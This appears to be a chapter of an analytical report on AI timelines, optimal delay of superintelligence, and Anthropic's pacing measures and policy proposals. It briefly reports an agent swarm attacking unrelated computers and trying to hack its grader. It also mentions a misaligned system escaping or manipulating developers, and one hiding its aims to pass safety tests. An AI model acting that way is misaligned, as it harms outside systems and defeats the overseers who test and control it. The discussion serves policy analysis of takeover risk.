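So far the comparison has assumed that preventing a catastrophe is equally valuable whenever it would happen. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, drops that assumption. It compares scenarios in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) or 2045 (long).

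The note distinguishes two ways to do good. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The other is to improve that future, for example by preventing a coup. This is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens, so an improvement loses half its value if that chance is 50%, but only a fifth if it is 80%.

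To compare the futures, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance that the world would clear four hurdles after avoiding a takeover. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures that clear all four. The percentages below are Taylor's, and each applies only if the world has cleared the hurdles listed above it.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
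| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reason well about values and strike good bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| **Taylor's value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.16** |
| **MacAskill's value of the future** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

(Forethought printed 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 figure, but the four percentages multiply to 0.16.)

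Of the dates they compared for the full automation of AI research, Taylor and MacAskill both rated 2035 as leading to the best future if takeover is avoided. A very early arrival leaves institutions little time to prepare and makes it easier for a few people to seize power. With a late arrival, China is more likely to lead, and both think extreme concentration of power is more likely there than in the United States. Taylor estimates that a future without takeover is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54% more. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prepare for the 2027 scenario instead only if they could cut the risk in that scenario by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points or so. The decision also depends on how likely each scenario is, which this comparison leaves out.

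Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately might well pass that test. Funders probably would not, because new projects cannot use tens of billions of dollars well within two years. With more time, funders could train people, start organisations and perhaps pay for AI researchers. The community that funds much of this work has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. But governments would also have had longer to take up the problem, so each extra dollar might achieve less.

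For people who want to improve the future after a takeover is avoided, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for timelines of ten years or more, mainly because it thinks takeover is less likely on those timelines. This advice may be too broad. Taylor put the risk of a coup in a US-dominated world at 22% on short timelines and 7% on long ones, so safeguards against coups could be worth more on short timelines, even if research on gradual disempowerment is worth more on long ones.

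Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that their percentages are guesses. They had expected the latest futures to look best, and say they could have ranked the earliest highest if they had made the estimates on another day. Their more durable point is that anyone comparing dates should ask what preventing a takeover would save.

### Does high risk make prevention less valuable?

The philosopher David Thorstad pushes this question much further. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the more dangerous the world is, the weaker the case for giving existential risk priority over problems such as poverty. Suppose each century of human life has the value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

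V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave every later century as it was. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Surviving it brings the value of the century itself plus the value of everything after it, which is v + V, or v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value whether r is high or low. If r is 20% per century, halving it this century raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, but the future is worth only five centuries because later dangers would probably end it. If r is 2%, the chance of survival rises by one percentage point and the future is worth fifty centuries.

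Many people who work on existential risk believe the danger is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important because of the vast future at stake. In this model, those beliefs conflict. Assuming that each century is more valuable than the last reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. If value grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of one present century. Reducing the risk in all future centuries by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of a present century.

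Half a century of human life is still worth a great deal, and people alive today have their own reasons to want to live through it. Ord pointed out in the interview with Wiblin that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Thorstad's challenge is also about how much to spend on existential risk compared with other causes. It matters less for how to divide that spending between early and late AI, because a lower value for the future makes both kinds of work less valuable.

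The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it. If people get through it, they may be safe for a very long time. Thorstad works this case out too. Let the high risk r last for N centuries, counting this one, and then fall to a low level q. The future after the dangerous period is worth v(1 − q)/q, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

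fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is never worth more than one century. The second can be enormous, but only if the dangerous period is short (small N) and the risk afterwards is very low (tiny q). If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth 2.8 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the cut is again worth only about a tenth of a century, because people would almost certainly die out before they reached safety.

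Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a drop (growing wisdom, richer societies that spend more on safety, and the settlement of other planets) and finds none of them strong enough. A colony on Mars would be little protection against a superintelligence that controlled the Earth. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period. *Charting the precipice* presents this possibility as central to the case for work on AI risk, because an aligned superintelligence might prevent the later catastrophes, while a misaligned one would leave nothing to protect. It is uncertain whether an aligned superintelligence would prevent them, and the control that made the world safe could also make a dictatorship permanent.

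But the reply does not require certainty that the time of perils is short. A person who gives only a 10% chance to the two-century version, and 90% to constant risk, should value the same cut at 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value under constant risk alone. *Extinction risk and longtermism* defends this open-mindedness by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years. To keep the value of prevention near Thorstad's low figure, a sceptic has to think a short time of perils very unlikely, rather than just unproven.

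### When a hedge is worth its cost

A *hedge* is a measure that uses resources whether or not a particular danger arrives, and helps if it does. Ord's example in the interview is a town beside a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. Preparing only for the more convenient forecast would leave the town unprepared for the other.

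For AI, imagine a government that could spend $3 billion on staff, equipment and drills for shutting down a dangerous system quickly. It thinks there is a 10% chance that such a system will appear within five years, before any slower protection is ready. If one does, the preparations would lower the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one percentage point. All these figures are invented. The expected benefit is

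0.10 × 0.01 × $20 trillion = $20 billion

The hedge is worth buying, unless the same $3 billion would do more good elsewhere. In general, a hedge is worth more than it costs when p × d × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the danger arrives early, d is how much the hedge would then lower the chance of disaster, L is the loss from a disaster, and C is the cost of the hedge.

In this example the hedge breaks even at p = 1.5%, so two forecasters who put the chance of early arrival at 5% and 60% should both support it without first settling their disagreement. If the hedge cost $100 billion, it would break even at 50%, and whether to fund it would depend on which forecaster was right. If the system could easily prevent people from shutting it down, d would be close to zero, and the drills would not be worthwhile even if early arrival were certain.

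Most likely, the five years will pass without a dangerous system appearing, and the $3 billion will look wasted. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this prospect kept people away from early dangers because they feared looking silly. Repeated warnings that come to nothing can also make the public less willing to listen later, and C should include that harm. If a measure slows down AI itself, C must also include the loss from delaying AI's benefits.

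## Whether delaying superintelligence is worth its cost

A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and perhaps ageing itself. Anyone who dies while developers are still making it safer misses that chance. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs these deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, and finds that people now alive could gain from launching it even if that risk were very high.

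### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some critics have compared the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the disease will soon kill them. The patient could also wait for a safer method and hope to survive until then. In this analogy, the disease is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day.

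Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. On this view, the loss of all later generations makes human extinction no worse than the deaths of the people it kills. He does not claim that this is the right view overall, and leaves the interests of future people for later work.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

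(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even a 90% chance of extinction would leave people with 140 expected years instead of 40. But this result depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned in comments on the online forum LessWrong. If only 1% of people lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be about 54 years and the break-even risk about 25%. A small group that used AI to seize power might well keep the treatment for itself.

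Life expectancy is also an incomplete guide to which risks are acceptable. A gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same life expectancy as killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept. When a reader made this comparison, Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant only to show when life expectancy goes up, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

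### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. After a year the risk is 18%, and the chance of success has risen from 80% to 82%, an increase of one part in 40. But in Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year. The gain and the loss almost cancel over a full year, and the best delay is about eight months.

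Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a cut of 10% a year). Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is about 19%. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this level, but not the level itself. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks.

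| Yearly cut in risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom printed 14.3 years for a 95% risk and a 1% cut, but his formula gives 31.4.)

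The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress. Waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast.

Bostrom then makes three cumulative changes. First, he discounts future years by 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is. Second, he assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good as life before it. Third, he assumes extra years are worth less as lives get longer, since ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would live for 1,390.

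| Version of the model | 20% risk, 10% yearly cut | 50% risk, 10% yearly cut | 50% risk, 1% yearly cut | 80% risk, 1% yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
| With discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| And better lives | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| And diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

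Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, which holds when safety research makes at least moderate progress. When progress is slow, the best delay can change from zero to 29 years and back to zero, depending on how much people value the distant future. Modest delays can also leave a lot of danger. In the last version, if the risk starts at 20% or more and falls by 10% a year, the launch still has roughly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

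The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die in old age, decades from now. If the death rate is 0.8% and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in the basic model is almost 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still years long.

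The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another 70 should want to wait 14 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Giving their interests extra weight, as many theories of fairness do, would shorten the best delay.

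### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had a system capable enough to launch, because they could test that system directly and use it to help with research. Progress would slow down once the easiest discoveries had been made.

In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A 50% risk would fall to 35% in less than four months and to 26% after 1.3 years, but it would take another five years to reach 20%. With discounting, better lives and diminishing value also included, the best pause is 1.3 years for a 50% risk and 6.3 years for an 80% risk.

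Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the system, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it widely. In some versions of the model, hurrying the first stage is worth considerable extra risk. Suppose the system would normally be ten years away, the risk is now 50%, and research cuts that risk by 5% a year until then. If developers could choose when to build the system, the best plan in the model would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26%, compared with 16% if they took the ten years and then paused for the same time.

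This plan assumes that a finished system does no harm until its developers launch it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that assumption, since a misaligned superintelligence might escape or manipulate its developers while they studied it. If they are right, catastrophe may come during the pause, and the time to slow down is before anyone builds the system. Hurrying to build it could also leave no time for the pause, because a company whose rivals are a few weeks behind cannot wait 1.3 years without losing its lead.

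Bostrom also considers a plan that depends on safety tests instead of a fixed date. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one version, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The model assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests, but a system that hid its aims would pass them, and developers would launch it sooner.

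### How a pause could do harm

Even if the best delay were known, nobody could simply choose it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less oversight, which would make a coup easier. Development could continue in secret or in less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended.

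A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge could likewise keep postponing superintelligence, especially if they were young and healthy enough to wait.

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. A leading company needs no new authority to pause, but it can do so only until a rival catches up, which may take only a few months. A government can enforce a longer pause, but with more risk of militarisation and of rules that outlast their purpose. A worldwide ban with inspections could close the military loophole, but the ban could become permanent and the system enforcing it could become oppressive. Bostrom thinks a short, verified halt to large training runs by the United States and China might avoid some of these problems.

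Most of Bostrom's examples involve pauses that are too narrow, badly timed or poorly enforced, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully more than reasons to hurry. But the danger that a pause becomes permanent increases the better the pause works. How much that matters depends on whether permanently giving up superintelligence would be a catastrophe or just a disappointment.

### State risk and step risk

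The best length of delay is very different if the aim is to prevent an existential catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses a distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* between state risks and step risks. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. A *step risk* comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Waiting can reduce the step risk from AI, but it exposes humanity to more state risk.

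McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point a year. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* put the state risks from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay would prevent about 300 times as much risk as it added.

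The comparison is closer when it includes other new technologies. McAleese used Ord's figures to calculate a combined risk of about 8% this century from engineered pandemics and other dangers that people might create, compared with 10% from AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people handle these technologies safely, so it might be better to build it first. McAleese concluded that delay would tend to reduce total risk if AI was more dangerous than everything else combined, and to increase it if AI was less dangerous.

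Comparing the total risks can be misleading, however, because whether to delay another year depends on how much each risk would change in that year. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk is about 0.08 percentage points a year, still far less than the one point by which a year of alignment research would reduce risk. Delay would be harder to justify if the other dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if alignment research had become very slow.

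McAleese's figures also show how much the best delay depends on whose interests count. The state risks and the other new technologies together carry about a 0.083% chance of existential catastrophe each year, while 2.5% of people die each year in Bostrom's model. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that a successful superintelligence would end all the other existential risks. Humanity would then have the best chance of survival if developers waited about 31 years, until the risk from AI was below 1%. In Bostrom's basic model, the delay that maximized the life expectancy of people now alive was eight months.

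McAleese's inputs are guesses from 2022, and a 31-year pause would be very hard to maintain. He also warned that cheap, powerful chips could eventually let many small groups build superintelligence, which would make coordination harder. He therefore favoured slowing other dangerous technologies, and perhaps chips, along with AI. This would reduce the harm from waiting as well as the risk.

### Future generations and consent

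In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction of his analysis to people alive today a "deniability clause". He means that Bostrom can publish a case for rushing ahead and then answer any objection by saying he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, and he dreads what policymakers might do with Bostrom's paper.

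Bostrom answered on LessWrong that ethics is complicated, so it is worth studying one part at a time. The paper does say that its analysis supports no particular policy. But it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that the analogy holds only if future people do not count, and a reader could easily miss that condition.

Some readers of the paper defended the restriction. One argued that if trillions of possible future people count fully, the billions alive today hardly matter, and that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Another reader objected that earlier generations who reasoned as Bostrom does would have risked humanity's future for any small chance of immortality.

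It is possible to give future people some weight without counting them all equally. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and asked what would happen if people now alive gave up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay that is best for people now alive gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years and leaves a risk of about 19%. Accepting 1,008 years instead would allow a delay of 11 years, which would lower the risk to about 6%. A fairly small concern for future people is therefore enough to undo much of the case for hurrying.

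Delay also raises the question of consent, because a heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for everyone whether to launch superintelligence. Häggström thinks they should launch it only with the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction, let alone 95%, in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, though the question did not mention longer lives.

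Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a related objection on LessWrong, that people want things life expectancy leaves out, such as a world that survives and that they can understand. Bostrom replied that a patient can still use an analysis of the risks, and that whoever decides about superintelligence will probably not do so through an ideal process. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who will die before a cure arrives. Still, failing to provide a cure that does not yet exist is different from exposing eight billion people to a new danger.

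### Other routes to a longer life

Bostrom's main results assume that, without superintelligence, people will keep dying at today's rates. He acknowledges that a breakthrough against ageing, whether from ordinary medicine or more limited AI, would make it worth waiting longer for superintelligence. This would be true even before the treatment existed, if people could confidently expect it within a few years.

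The effect can be large. In the version where the system is ready now and the risk falls quickly at first, if medicine had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a 50% risk, and from 6.3 to 18 years for an 80% risk. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the pauses would be about 15 and 34 years.

One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom responded that research on ageing had been slow and that treatments might be too expensive for most people. He agreed that better medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, as would better cryonics, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Funding research on ageing would therefore be a useful hedge for supporters of a long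 pause, because it would help people even if superintelligence never arrived and would weaken the main argument for hurrying.

### The pace of safety research is a guess

The best delay depends heavily on how quickly research reduces the risk from superintelligence, which no one has measured. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 80%, the best delay is 14.3 years if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, 13.8 years at 10% and 1.9 years at 90%. Although the first two delays are nearly equal, the risk remaining at launch would be 69% if research cuts it by 1% a year and 19% at 10%.

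The pause itself could also change the pace of progress. Researchers might make more progress if they had time to check one another's work, or less if they had no new models to study. Bostrom assumes a burst of progress after the system is ready, which is plausible, but he chose its size and length himself.

Decision-makers could ask each year whether to wait one more, instead of forecasting decades of research. At a risk of 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile in Bostrom's basic model if it would cut the risk by about two percentage points. At the world's actual death rate, a cut of about two-thirds of a point would be enough. But decision-makers would have to detect such a small change, and even the honest tests in Bostrom's model usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

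## Anthropic's training delay and the US debate on slowing AI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. No law required the delay. Supporters of *pacing*, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, want the whole industry to make similar choices.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for pacing AI development in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6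 to 12 months a more capable swarm could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models. Amodei believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if pacing gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. Bostrom makes a similar assumption in his model of the best delay.

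### What Anthropic announced

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

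Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones. This pause applies to models it has already trained, though some news reports confused it with the training delay. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company found that its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring.

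The third measure is a *waiting period*, a set time during which a company may not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day period after training each model that advances the frontier.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Evaluators from METR and two other outside organisations are also inside the company, with access similar to an employee's.

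A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and need its computers for later stages of training anyway. The embedded evaluators are well placed to check this, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement alone. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much, although share prices move for many reasons.

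### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law.

| Principle | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model |
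| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as the company describes |
| A speed limit | Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | The government slows AI development when safety has not kept up |

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without people taking part in the process or understanding it. AI cannot yet do this. For years, companies have used AI for smaller jobs, such as filtering training data, so a law against all use of AI in AI research would ban a lot of ordinary work. A waiting period lets that work continue with older models. A government agency could make the period much longer than 90 days.

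Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states could pass stricter laws. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

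### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much Anthropic's measures and the proposed speed limit would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
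| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The "superhuman AI researcher" that the group now expects in 2027 would fully automate AI research. Automating white-collar work would need AI that is better than top human experts at almost everything, which is closer to superintelligence.

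The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given during those six weeks. If, for illustration, the new model made research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

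A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new model. It also slows research more when AI is improving faster. Suppose the speed of research depends entirely on the AI that a company uses. If AI doubled the speed of research every year, using two-month-old models would slow research by about 11%. If AI doubled it every two months, the same wait would slow research by half. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

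Even so, the proposed wait would not provide the year or two Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the newest. Their results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both used the AI Futures Project's model.

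These estimates cover only part of Amodei's plan. Nobody can calculate the delay from letting a regulator block dangerous models without knowing how often the regulator would block them. But the AI Futures Project generously assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would also do little to slow the industry if a competitor with no such wait overtook Anthropic.

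The AI Futures Project's model has recently been wrong about the pace of progress. In August, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be progressing at least 1.7 times as fast by November. METR's study of Anthropic then implied a speed-up of that size. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched it, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. That range is much longer than any delay in the table.

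The estimated delays may still be more reliable than the dates. If the model puts a milestone six months too early both with and without a waiting period, the difference between the two dates may be about right. An error about how quickly progress accelerates would matter more, because the same wait means more lost research in a faster takeoff.

Anthropic's measures could also reduce risk without delaying AI, since researchers who move to safety work can make the next model safer whenever it arrives. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capabilities research. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. Cutting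 capabilities research as well lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point under the rules Gan tested. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured, and even the lower figures leave an enormous risk.

### Safety thresholds or limits on computing power

Amodei describes two ways a government could slow AI. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block models that reach a certain level of capability unless safety has improved to match. He is open to both but prefers the second, because companies that wanted to move faster would have to make their models safer first.

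The AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable would cut that share to 19% and shift most of the difference to serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay a very rapid takeoff by about a year.

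An auditor can measure a share of computing power more easily than a regulator can judge whether a model is safe enough. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. For example, METR's October review rated the risk as low but found Anthropic's report inadequate, so a regulator with the same evidence could have defended either letting the company continue or stopping it. However, a cap on computing power doesn't reward a company for being careful, and better methods could let companies do more with the same share.

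The two approaches can also work together. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project compare caps with waiting periods, which they call "deployment lags". They rate caps as similar or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable, so companies could agree not to go below a certain level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because companies could cheat (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). For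 example, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z, and it would score badly on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that the limit would also miss improvements made after pretraining.

### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei thinks a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that AI could bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

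Lifland thinks this would take longer. The AI Futures Project does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI helping them, and thinks many years of slowdown would be necessary. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. The group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If China refused any deal, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

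Lifland admits that Amodei never explicitly says domestic measures would be enough, and the third step of Amodei's September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also accepts that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. The disagreement is mainly about how much alignment research remains. The United States might be able to slow down for one year without losing its lead, but if the research needs ten years, a law that binds only American companies cannot give researchers enough time.

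Amodei's argument assumes that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic criticism that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these methods may fail on the first system strong enough to take over.

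America's lead over China may also be larger than the gap between their models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, because extra chips can run extra AI researchers. Parrack considers ways the advantage could fail to hold, including China pooling its chips or obtaining more despite export controls.

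### Could one company pause alone?

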